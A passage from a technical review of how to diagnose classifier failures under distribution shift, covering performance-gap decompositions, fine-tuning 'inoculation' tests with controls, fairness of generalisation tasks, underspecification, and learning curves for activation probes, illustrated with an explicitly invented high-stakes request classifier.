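| Kind of request and annotator agreement | pq/(p + q) | 5.1 | 1.7 | 22.4 |
| Kind of request | Smaller of p and q | 6.3 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Kind of request | Threshold, ε = 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 21.8 |
| Kind of request | Threshold, ε = 0.5 | 16.8 | 14.0 | −1.5 |

With ε = 0.5, the threshold excludes plain requests because they are four times as common in the ordinary set. This leaves only indirect requests in S, which changes the result completely. In their experiments, Cai and colleagues found that the first two definitions gave similar results but the threshold definition was sensitive to the cut-off, and they advise against it.

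### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether people have jobs, using census data with known types of shift that they had created. In the first experiment, they trained the model on data from West Virginia and tested it on data from Maryland, without giving it information about education. In the other two, the target was the general population, but one training set contained only people aged 25 or under and the other contained too many of them. The table gives the terms in percentage points.

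| Training data | Mix term | Labelling term | Unfamiliar-input term | Remedy | Accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | Add education to the inputs | 61% → 70% |
| Only people aged 25 or under | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

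The labelling term accounts for most of the drop in the first experiment (standard error about 1 point), although "employed" means the same thing in both states. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and education affects employment, so people in the two states with the same model inputs had different chances of having a job. A text classifier can have the same problem when the answer depends on context missing from the prompt. The remedy is to add that context, since relabelling would not help.

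In the second experiment, nearly all the lost accuracy appears in the unfamiliar-input term, as expected when the training data contain no older people. Surprisingly, this term is also the largest in the third experiment, at 5.15 points, even though the training data included people of every age and reweighting alone raised accuracy by 11 points. A large unfamiliar-input term therefore doesn't prove that the training data lacked the necessary examples. There may have been too few of them to have much influence on what the model learned. The employment models were also very simple, built from decision trees with only two levels of questions, and such models often have to do badly on one group to do well on another.

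In the satellite experiment, Cai and colleagues took land-use classifiers trained on labelled images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. One model had ordinary training. The other used DANN, which also takes unlabelled images from the later period and trains a network to produce internal features from which a classifier can't tell old images from new ones. The DANN model was no more accurate on the new images than the ordinary one, although DANN should help with unfamiliar images.

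For each model, Cai and colleagues used the features from the network's second-to-last layer as Z. With ordinary training, the mix term was 2.82 points, the labelling term −0.04 and the unfamiliar-input term 4.62. With DANN, the mix term fell to 0.25 and the unfamiliar-input term to 1.49, but the labelling term rose to 5.29. DANN made the features of the two sets of images more similar, as intended, but images with the same features now had different land uses in the two periods. The total loss of accuracy was almost the same, at 7.4 points with ordinary training and 7.0 with DANN.

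Cai and colleagues tested both models on the same images with the same labels, but the labelling term is close to zero for one model and large for the other. The term therefore depends on the chosen features as well as the labels. Decomposing a probe's performance gap using a language model's activations will probably give different results at different layers.

### Which inputs are responsible

A large mix term doesn't identify the inputs that caused it. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) adds a second level that divides the mix and labelling terms among individual variables, such as length, topic or directness for a text classifier.

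For each group of variables, the method measures how much of the variation in performance loss across different kinds of case a shift in only those variables would explain. It then gives each variable a Shapley value, its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the variables. Suppose a shift in length alone explains 30% of the variation, a shift in topic alone explains 50%, and both together explain 70%. Length contributes 30% if added first and 20% if added after topic, so its share is 25%. Topic's share is 45%.

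Feng and colleagues applied this decomposition to a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The model's accuracy fell from 70% on general patients to 53% on patients with heart failure, mainly because of differences in the inputs. Almost every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did little to identify the cause. The decomposition assigned most of the effect to two diagnoses, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental health and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use. There was too little data to establish which diagnosis mattered more.

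In a second study, a model that predicts whether people have public health insurance was 84% accurate in Nebraska but only 66% accurate in Louisiana. This time the drop came mainly from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, and annual income was by far the most important variable. Feng and colleagues suggest that the same income may mean something different in a state with a different cost of living.

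An average can also hide a group on which performance falls far more than on the rest. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure called SHIFT to look for such groups. The tester first chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss of performance that would matter, for example 5% of the data and 5 points. SHIFT then uses half the data to find a group that seems to exceed these limits and the other half to test whether it does. It runs separate tests for input shift and labelling shift. If a test finds such a group, SHIFT checks whether a shift in a few variables could account for the loss.

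When another model for hospital readmissions was moved from a university hospital to one serving mostly poorer patients, its average accuracy fell by 6.1 points. SHIFT found a group, made up of 41.8% of the new patients, for which accuracy fell by 15.4 points. The number of emergency visits was the leading explanation for both types of shift. Singh and colleagues found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test for input shift no longer found a significantly affected group. Much of the apparent change in patients was therefore a data-processing error, and retraining the model would have been a poor way to fix it.

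Singh and colleagues also studied the move from Nebraska to Louisiana, with a newly trained insurance model. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a group that made up about half the Louisiana data. Using SHIFT, they found that demographic variables could explain the loss, whereas the earlier analysis by Feng and colleagues had ranked income first. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as background and did not rank them, and SHIFT tests whether a set of variables is enough to explain the loss, not whether it is the most important one. Still, the two methods would have led a developer to different conclusions about what to fix.

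SHIFT lists a set of variables as a possible explanation when its test fails to rule that set out. With little data, the test can rule out almost nothing, so a long list of explanations may only mean that the sample was small. Singh and colleagues recommend that the smallest group of interest contain at least 100 items. EdgeBench-Pilot has only 91 prompts, so it is too small for this analysis. A stress set of 1,000 prompts would be large enough to search for groups that make up at least a tenth of it.

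Neither method solves the problem of missing overlap. Both assess the input term by estimating how the model would do on the new inputs under the old relation between input and outcome, and that relation does not exist for inputs the old data lack. SHIFT's implementation limits the domain classifier's probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the density ratios finite but may also hide a complete lack of overlap. A tester could apply either method to the familiar half of the invented stress set but would have to exclude the agent instructions. In the familiar half, the gap of 16.8 points splits evenly into 8.4 for inputs and 8.4 for labels.

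Both methods were designed for tables of named variables, which prompts don't have. However, Singh and colleagues ran the first stage of SHIFT on text, using a classifier that flags toxic comments on online articles. They described each comment by the 768 numbers in the classifier's internal representation of it, and compared comments that mention women with all the others. Average accuracy was 1.3 points lower on comments mentioning women, but SHIFT detected a group, making up at least 5% of the comments, for which input shift had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. It found no significant effect of labelling shift.

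The 768 numbers have no names, so the second stage could not be used to explain the result. Singh and colleagues read the affected comments with help from GPT-4o and noticed that those mentioning women discussed politics, society, race and identity more often. They offer this change of topic only as a possible cause. One way to test it would be to rewrite the affected comments on other topics while keeping the mention of women and the toxicity label.

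## Refitting the predictor on a few stress examples

The decomposition left 12.5 points of the invented classifier's gap unexplained, because the ordinary data contain nothing like the stress set's instructions to software agents. Training the classifier on a few of these prompts shows how easily it can learn to handle the rest. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) made this into a general test, which can be called the refit test. Fine-tuning means training a fitted model further on new data, and "inoculation" compares the stress examples to the small dose of a germ in a vaccine.

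### Procedure and outcomes

The test needs a stress set large enough to divide.

1. Split the stress set into a refit set and a test set. Liu and colleagues used refit sets of up to 1,000 examples.
2. Measure the predictor's error on the stress test set and on the ordinary test set.
3. Continue training the predictor on a small sample from the refit set. Stop when its accuracy on a separate batch of ordinary items has not improved for five passes through the sample.
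4. Measure both errors again.
5. Repeat with larger samples, each of which includes the smaller ones.

Let R_P and R_Q be the ordinary and stress errors before refitting, and R_P′ and R_Q′ the errors afterwards. Refitting closes (R_Q − R_Q′)/(R_Q − R_P) of the gap between stress and ordinary error, and raises ordinary error by R_P′ − R_P. Suppose that refitting on 100 prompts lowers the invented classifier's stress error from 37.5% to 13% and raises its ordinary error from 8.2% to 8.5%. It has then closed 24.5 of the 29.3 points, or 84% of the gap, while adding 0.3 points to the ordinary error.

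Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes.

- The gap closes and ordinary performance holds up. They take this to mean that the original training data lacked variety, and that this type of model can handle the stress examples.
- Neither score changes. They take this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in the model, which can't adapt even after seeing examples.
- Ordinary performance falls, whatever happens on the stress set. The two data sets then conflict in some way, perhaps because their labels occur in different proportions or because one has a spurious cue that the other lacks.

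### Six stress tests for sentence pairs

Liu and colleagues tried the method mainly on tests from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). For that paper, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues studied the mistakes a leading classifier made on MNLI's premise–hypothesis pairs, then wrote rules that generate many pairs with similar difficulties. The table gives the range of scores for the six models they tested, whose accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs was between 64% and 74%. Guessing gives an accuracy of 33%.

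| Test | Change | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Add "and true is true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true" | 47–58% |
| Negation | Add "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true" | 40–52% |
| Length mismatch | Add "and true is true" to the premise five times | A short premise followed by the five repetitions | 48–64% |
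| Spelling errors | Misspell a word in the hypothesis | "I saw Tipper with him at teh movie" | 51–68% |
| Numerical reasoning | Change a number, or put "more than" or "less than" before one | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement"; "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" | 21–31% |
| Antonymy | Replace a word with its opposite | "I love the Cinderella story"; "I hate the Cinderella story" | 6–36% |

The added phrases in the first three tests are always true, so they leave the correct label unchanged. Three annotators' own labels for word-overlap pairs matched the reference labels 91% of the time, so the odd phrasing didn't confuse people much.

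A test can be hard for reasons its name doesn't suggest. Naik and colleagues expected the word "not" to make models answer "contradiction" too often, but those errors did not increase on the negation test. Models wrongly answered "neutral" more often instead, probably because the extra words made the two sentences less alike. A model refitted on a few of these examples could therefore recover on the test without learning anything about negation.

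### What refitting did

Liu and colleagues refitted two sentence-pair classifiers, ESIM and a decomposable attention model. Both are far weaker than current language models, so the results are useful mainly for showing how the test behaves.

On word overlap and negation, refitting ESIM on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the number in its original training, closed over 90% of its gap and left its ordinary accuracy high. The spelling and length gaps barely changed for either model. A version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter did no better on misspellings, so unknown words were not its only problem. ESIM's length gap was only 2.5 points to begin with, so its persistence is little evidence of a fundamental weakness.

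On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and the other model with 750, but both became substantially worse on ordinary pairs. Liu and colleagues left out the antonymy test because all its pairs are contradictions, so after a few examples a model could get a perfect score by always answering "contradiction".

They also tested models that answer questions about a passage, using Adversarial SQuAD, which Robin Jia and Percy Liang published in 2017. Each passage ends with an extra sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. For example, one question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the extra sentence gives the jersey number of a quarterback in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Refitting BiDAF on 400 of these examples closed over 60% of the gap between its scores on ordinary and adversarial questions, but lowered its performance on ordinary SQuAD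 questions by 7%. A second system, QANet, showed the same pattern.

### How a gap can close for the wrong reason

A model can get most of the numerical test right without arithmetic, which it would be unlikely to learn from 100 sentence pairs. Liu and colleagues found that three rules correctly classify 82% of the test's 7,596 pairs without comparing any numbers. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", the label is "contradiction". Otherwise, the label is "neutral" or "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis), depending on which sentence contains the phrase.

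Leakage between the refit set and the test set is a less likely explanation. Naik and colleagues made three pairs from each original sentence, and Liu and colleagues split the pairs at random, so pairs from the same sentence could end up in both sets. But with 100 refit examples, only about 3% of the test pairs would share an original sentence with a refit example.

The two papers also describe the pairs differently. In Naik and colleagues' recipe, entailed pairs have "more than" or "less than" in the hypothesis, and neutral pairs have it in the premise. Liu and colleagues' counts reverse this. The mix-up makes no difference if it is only in their description, but if the sentences were reversed in the data file itself, many labels would be wrong and the refitted models would have learned wrong answers. This is less likely for the data as Naik and colleagues built them, because in their own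 check at least two of three annotators agreed with the label on 91 of 100 sampled pairs.

Adversarial SQuAD has a similar shortcut, because the misleading sentence always comes last. Liu and colleagues suspect that the refitted models used its position, and note that Jia and Liang had already seen models learn to ignore the final sentence. Ignoring it would also explain some of the drop in performance on ordinary passages, where the last sentence may contain the answer.

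Ordinary accuracy won't always reveal such a shortcut. No ordinary MNLI pair is likely to end in "and false is not true", so a model can learn to disregard that phrase without losing ordinary accuracy. Naik and colleagues had found a case of this a year earlier. They added a copy of every training item with the negation phrase attached and retrained a simple network, the BiLSTM. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 70.2%. But it scored only 49.0% on pairs ending in "and green is not red", which showed that it had learned to handle one phrase, a limitation the first two figures did not reveal.

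Refitting can also close a gap by teaching the predictor a different labelling rule. If the stress set's author counts only physical danger as high-stakes and every stress prompt looks like a work order, the invented classifier can learn to apply that narrower rule to work orders and keep its old rule for chat messages. It will then score well on both tests, even though many of its original answers to the stress prompts were correct under the old rule. Relabelling both sets under a single rule before refitting avoids this.

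### Why a gap may stay open

A gap that remains after refitting may reflect the training settings more than the model. Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, tried three learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model, and training did not converge at two of them. A tester who had tried only those two might have concluded that the model could not adapt. The stopping rule can have a similar effect. With 100 examples in batches of 32, five passes change the model only about 20 times, and training may end there if ordinary accuracy has not improved.

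Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by trying several learning rates and reporting the one with the best stress score, but choosing the best score on the test items overstates accuracy. Suppose four learning rates each give a true accuracy of 70%, and the tester measures them on 100 prompts. Each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the best of four independent scores would average about 75%. The real bias is smaller because all four models are tested on the same prompts, and it shrinks as the test set grows. Choosing the learning rate on a separate portion of the stress set, used for neither fitting nor testing, removes the bias.

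The refit set may also be too small, so the procedure uses several sizes. If stress error is still falling at the largest size, the result is inconclusive. Wrong labels also limit how far the measured error can fall. If 15% of the stress labels are wrong at random, even a perfect predictor would show an error of 15%, and refitting could not legitimately lower it further.

Sometimes refitting teaches the predictor little, because the stress items are familiar in kind but harder. A few blurry or atypical photographs, for example, don't teach a classifier much about other blurry ones. Lu, Nott and colleagues distinguish harder data from different data in the title of their paper *Harder or Different?*, from ICML's *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)*. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) suggests that a later copy of ImageNet's test set is harder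 in this way. Models scored lower on the copy, possibly because the two sets differ in how often annotators had chosen an image as an example of its label.

An experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, shows how hard it is to interpret an unchanged score. Researchers made a new test set by closely following the original procedure, but *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that a standard network scored 8 to 9 points lower on it. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), the researchers added 1,010 of the new images to the training data, retrained a different network from scratch and tested it on the remaining 1,011. It scored 85.1% and 85.4% on two different splits, compared with 84.9% without the extra images.

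The 2018 paper took this as further evidence that the new images did not differ much from the old. Its successor, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reports the same experiment but adds that the network may have been unable to learn the difference. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest gain, since the new images made up about 2% of the combined training data and each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) later reported that adjusting the network to unlabelled test images improved results on the new test set. So adaptation could help with these images, even though adding 1,010 of them to the training data had made no clear difference.

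### Why ordinary accuracy may fall

Gupta and colleagues ran refit tests with a model based on RoBERTa-Large, on a task in which the premise is a table of facts from Wikipedia. In one experiment they edited details in the hypotheses, such as a number or a name, to either keep or reverse the label. They then refitted the model on 100 edited pairs.

| Test items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
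|---|---|---|
| All ordinary pairs | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary pairs, neutral ones excluded | 68.9% | 68.1% |
| Edited pairs with the same label | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Edited pairs with the opposite label | 51.5% | 57.9% |

Gupta and colleagues classify this as the third outcome and suggest that the model relies on spurious cues that differ between the two data sets. Most of the 7.4-point drop probably has a simpler cause, which is that the model became worse at recognising neutral pairs after seeing 100 edited pairs that included none. Accuracy on ordinary pairs that were not neutral fell by less than a point.

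A missing label doesn't explain all their results. In a second experiment, they swapped facts between tables, so that the correct answer depended on the table even where the table contradicted the real world. Refitting on 100 of these pairs raised accuracy on pairs with reversed labels from 44.0% to 50.4%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs that weren't neutral from 72.0% to 66.1%.

Forgetting is another possible cause, since a model trained on one kind of example can get worse at what it learned before. To check, the tester can mix ordinary items into the refit set, with all labels in their usual proportions. If the loss in performance disappears, the ordinary and stress examples were compatible and forgetting was the cause. If it remains, the two sets may contain conflicting labels, or the model may be too limited to handle both.

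### Controls for a refit test

Random splitting is a weak check because stress prompts from one template are so alike. The tester should instead keep whole templates out of the refit set or, if several people wrote the prompts, keep out all the prompts by some of those writers. The table continues the invented example. The stress set's writer used 20 templates, and the 100 refit prompts come from ten of them. A second writer has produced another stress set for the same task without seeing the first.

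| Further training | Ordinary test error | Stress error, same ten templates | Stress error, other ten templates | Error on second author's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 36% |
| 100 stress prompts | 8.5% | 13% | 31% | 33% |
| Same prompts, shuffled labels | 9.5% | 34% | 35% | 34% |

Refitting closes 84% of the gap on the ten templates it used, 22% on the other templates and 11% on the second author's set. Most of what the classifier learned was specific to those ten templates. Even the 22% is uncertain, because with 250 test prompts the 95% interval around the 31% error rate runs from about 25% to 37%.

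A second stress set is most useful when it shares as little as possible with the first. For instance, Lu and colleagues built CIFAR-10.2, another copy of CIFAR-10, with different annotators, so it is unlikely to repeat every quirk of the earlier one. An easier option is to alter the original stress set so that a suspected shortcut no longer works. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, did this for Adversarial SQuAD by shuffling the sentences in each passage, so that the misleading sentence could be anywhere.

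They refitted a small language model, ELECTRA-Small, on up to 700 examples chosen in different ways. The "ambiguous" examples were those for which the model's score varied most during a trial training run. The table gives F1 scores.

| Refit examples | SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD | Adversarial SQuAD, shuffled sentences | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 49.8 |
| 700 at random | 84.2 | 81.3 | 73.9 | 48.0 |
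| 700 with misleading sentences | 83.3 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.6 | 83.4 | 76.0 | 46.9 |

The random examples closed 67% of the original gap on Adversarial SQuAD but only 28% on the shuffled version. Scores on the shuffled version levelled off and then fell as the random sample grew, which supports the suspicion that the model was learning the position of the misleading sentence. The ambiguous examples closed 81% of the gap on Adversarial SQuAD and 40% on the shuffled version, so the model had learned something more general, though its scores dropped more on SQuAD and on TriviaQA, a separate set of trivia questions.

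These gains may be too high because Chen and Tanrikulu do not describe keeping the refit questions out of the test. 700 refit questions would be 39% of the 1,787 questions in their version of Adversarial SQuAD. Shuffling sentences wouldn't correct for any overlap, since the questions and answers stay the same.

Refitting on shuffled labels separates what a predictor learns about the answers from what it learns about the data set as a whole. Shuffling keeps the prompts and the proportion of each label but breaks the link between prompts and labels. If high-stakes requests are more common in the stress set, the invented classifier can still learn to flag more requests. In the example, this accounts for up to 3.5 of the 24.5 points gained on the refit templates and 2 of the 3 points gained on the second author's set. The control is especially informative for a set like Naik and colleagues' antonymy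 test, where all the labels are the same. Shuffling them changes nothing, so the refitted model would improve just as much. Training on random labels can also damage a predictor, so the tester should use few examples and average over several shuffles.

The easiest control is to fit a simple baseline, such as a word-count classifier, to the same 100 prompts and test it on the same held-out prompts. If it does about as well as the refitted predictor, closing the gap does not require the ability the stress set was meant to test. It also helps to look for short rules by hand, because a classifier that pools word counts across the two sentences of a pair would miss the rules for the numerical test, which depend on where "more than" appears.

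All these checks also work for reward models and probes. For instance, a tester can refit a deception probe on texts in several writing styles and test it on others. Some kinds of prompt need more examples than others, so separate results for indirect requests and agent instructions are more informative than a single curve.

Even if the gap closes under every control, we still can't tell whether the original errors were generalisation failures. The 100 prompts may have supplied information that the training data lacked, or they may only have led the classifier to use information that was already there.

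## Whether the training data could have taught the right answer

An error is a generalisation failure only if a learner could have avoided it using the training data. Sometimes two labelling rules fit every training item but give different labels to a stress prompt. A learner that picks the wrong rule hasn't overlooked anything in its data. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger et al., 2019) argues that a stress test is fair only if the training data are sufficient for the generalisation it requires. Otherwise, a poor score may come from a gap in the data that no model could overcome.

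### A formal condition

Geiger and colleagues define fairness for tasks that we solve in steps. For example, we work out 2 × (3 + 4) by adding first and then multiplying. We can draw such a task as a tree, with the symbols at the bottom and a function at each branching point that combines the results from below.

Their definition uses a simple baseline learner that is given the shape of the tree. For each training example, it also receives the correct result at every branching point and the final answer. It memorises what each function returned for each input, and it solves a new example by looking up these results from the bottom of the tree to the top. A training set is fair if this baseline gets every example right. This is guaranteed if the training set includes the result of every function in the tree for every input that function can receive.

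Their smallest example uses sentences of propositional logic, made from T (true) and F (false). The symbol ¬ reverses a truth value, and ε leaves it unchanged. The conditional A ⇒ B is false only when A is true and B is false.

| Set | Sentence | Inner step | Outer step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F is F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T is T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F is T |
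| Training | F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T is T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | T ⇒ F is F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | εT = T | T ⇒ T is T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | F ⇒ T is T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | εF = F | F ⇒ F is T |

None of the test sentences are in the baseline's training data, but it gets all four right. For T ⇒ ¬T, it finds the value of ¬T in the third training sentence and the value of T ⇒ F in the first. Four training sentences are enough because the conditional takes only truth values as input, so it doesn't matter whether a T came from εT or ¬F. Without the third training sentence, the data wouldn't show the value of ¬T or F ⇒ F, and the baseline couldn't answer the first or last test sentence.

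A learner needs the results of the inner steps to learn the right answer. If trained only on the final answers, it could learn that ε gives F and ¬ gives T, whatever follows them. This rule fits all four training sentences but gives the wrong answer for T ⇒ ¬T and T ⇒ εT.

### Neural networks on a fair test

Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger test from premise–hypothesis pairs. For example, "every tall kid happily kicks every rock" implies "no tall kid does not kick some large rock". They replaced the English words with artificial ones and trained small networks from scratch, so the networks had no earlier knowledge of the language. The tree allows more than 10²⁶ pairs, and the training set had 500,000 of them. Geiger and colleagues confirmed that the baseline could learn the task perfectly from this training set.

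The researchers trained four standard networks and two designed for this task, which combine the premise and the hypothesis phrase by phrase in a single tree. All six also learned from the correct relations between matching phrases. The three labels were equally common, so random guessing gives 33% accuracy.

| Network | How it reads the pair | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
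| CBoW | Averages the words of each sentence | 88.0% | 54.0% |
| TreeNN | Builds a separate tree for each sentence | 67.0% | 53.7% |
| LSTM | Reads each sentence word by word | 98.4% | 52.5% |
| Attention LSTM | Reads word by word and matches words across the pair | 73.7% | 47.3% |
| CompTreeNN | Builds one joint tree | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| CompTreeNTN | Builds one joint tree, with a richer way of combining phrases | 99.9% | 90.3% |

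The LSTM learned almost all its training examples but got only about half the test right. Because the training set was fair, Geiger and colleagues attribute such failures to the design of the networks. Three of the standard networks compress each of the two sentences into a single list of numbers before comparing them, and the fourth can match words but can't build an answer in repeated steps. Doubling the length of those lists made almost no difference. When the researchers withheld the phrase relations, all six networks failed, as expected, because the test was no longer fair.

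Geiger and colleagues also show that some earlier tests were unfair. One, by Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema, held out all pairs that are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, such as "no dog barks" and "every dog does not bark". Because only those pairs showed how certain quantifiers interact with negation, a network that failed on them may still have learned everything it could from its training data.

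### What the condition depends on

Whether a training set is fair depends on what assumptions are built into the baseline before training. In the propositional example, the baseline has a built-in assumption that the conditional uses only the result of the inner step. A learner without that assumption could get every inner step right and still label whole sentences by a surface pattern, answering F if the sentence starts with T and contains ε, and T otherwise. This pattern fits all the training answers but gets two of the four test sentences wrong. The training data therefore don't determine the right answers for such a learner, even though the test is formally fair. The standard networks were in a similar position, so their low scores may reflect the lack of a useful assumption rather than a failure to use evidence in the data.

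A learner can also have information that the baseline lacks. A classifier built on a pretrained language model may have learned what "not" means during pretraining, so it might succeed even with a training set that is unfair by this definition. Gaps in that training set therefore don't necessarily excuse the classifier's errors.

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) defines a measure of coverage that depends only on the data set. Roughly, the measure covers an input if a learner could handle it by swapping fragments that play the same role in the training data. An algorithm can compute this coverage before any test, but only for tasks whose inputs are fixed-length sequences of discrete symbols. The definition also assumes a particular way of generalising, since a learner might correctly handle inputs outside the coverage other than by pattern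 matching.

Neither condition is practical for ordinary text, because nobody can list the functions that make a request high-stakes, so a tester can only apply the idea informally. Suppose the invented classifier's label depends on how serious the consequences could be and on whether a person reads the answer before anything happens. The training items are chat messages, so a person always reads the answer. "Delete the only copy of the patient records" is high-stakes under any sensible rule, and the training data probably contain enough for the classifier to recognise it. "Fetch the current share price" may be high-stakes if the answer goes straight to a trading system, but the classifier can't learn how to weigh that from chat messages. The tester could sort the agent instructions into these two groups before looking at the classifier's answers. This sorting would require judgement, so other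 people should check it.

A company that puts the classifier in front of a software agent needs the right answer whether or not the training data could have taught it. The distinction matters to the company mainly because it affects the remedy. A better learner might recognise the danger to the patient records from the same training items, but for the share price, someone has to supply the missing rule, through new examples or some other means.

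### When the data leave several predictors equally good

Like the four logic sentences, natural training data can be consistent with more than one answer. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on ordinary held-out data. These predictors may have learned different rules, and their scores on that data don't show which rule is right.

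D'Amour and colleagues' simplest case is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average length of an infection D. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 days and when β = 0.4 and D = 10 days, but infections peak at about 23% of the population with the first pair and about 40% with the second. They found pairs of values that fit the same early data but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

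Underspecification differs from structural failure, in which the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. The skin cancer classifier that relied on surgeons' ink is an example of structural failure. Repeating the training can help tell the two apart, because a structural failure should appear in every run, while underspecified predictors vary from one run to the next.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MNLI's premise–hypothesis pairs, varying only the order of the examples and the starting values of the final classification layer. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary pairs. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best version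 had not fully learned the difference. Results were fairly consistent on five of HANS's six main categories. The exception was the category that includes the swapped pairs, where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words and does not follow from it.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained copies of BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. Ordinary accuracy again varied by only about a point. Its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was 0.07, and with accuracy on most of Naik and colleagues' stress tests it was below 0.2. Choosing the model with the best ordinary accuracy would therefore have been a poor way to find one that did well on these tests. Results on different stress tests were also only weakly correlated with each other, so a model's result on one is little help in predicting its results on the others.

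A stable average doesn't rule out underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times and tested it on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Average accuracy was 25.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between runs. Yet two runs gave different answers for 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 25% for ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object. If someone retrains the invented classifier ten times and its error on agent instructions is always about 50%, it is worth checking whether it misclassifies the same prompts each time. Different mistakes would suggest that the training data don't determine the answers to those prompts.

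Another check is to retrain the model without the suspected shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records and found that its predictions depended partly on the time of day. A version trained without time stamps did equally well on ordinary data, so the shortcut was not necessary for that performance.

Results may vary by chance from run to run even when the training set is formally fair. Five runs of CompTreeNN on Geiger and colleagues' test averaged 80.2%, with a 95% interval of almost 8 points either way.

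### Ceilings and learning curves for probes

For conversations, we can replace the formal condition with an experiment that trains a predictor on one kind of conversation and tests it on another. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) did this with probes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply is harmful, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. The main experiments used activations from the language model Gemma-3-27B-IT.

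The 14 evaluation sets contained 6,462 conversations in total. The four high-stakes sets came from McKenzie and colleagues and included chats, medical records and software agents using tools. Each of the six instruction sets covered a different way of failing to follow an instruction, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or repeating the answer to an earlier question. Each pair of examples had the same user messages but different final replies, so the topic alone did not reveal the label.

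Checkervarty first measured a ceiling for each concept by training the same type of probe on the evaluation sets themselves. With cross-validation, the probe was trained on four fifths of the data and scored on the rest, and this was repeated until every item had been tested. The average AUROC was about 0.98 for all three concepts, so a much lower score with other training data can't mean that this type of probe is unable to learn the labels.

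Four language models then wrote training conversations. A general prompt gave them only a definition of the concept and one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four authoring models.

| Concept | Ceiling | Detailed prompt, 10 samples | Detailed prompt, 80 samples | Detailed prompt, 590 samples | General prompt, 590 samples |
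|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Harmful | 0.98 or more | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

To compare the learning curves, Checkervarty fitted each with the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k)),

where A(n) is the AUROC after n samples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls its steepness. When n equals m, the probe has made half of its eventual gain, so m is called the half-gain size. Its median was 22 samples for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction. Individual values are uncertain, and for a third of the curves that weren't flat the 95% interval for m spans more than a factor of ten.

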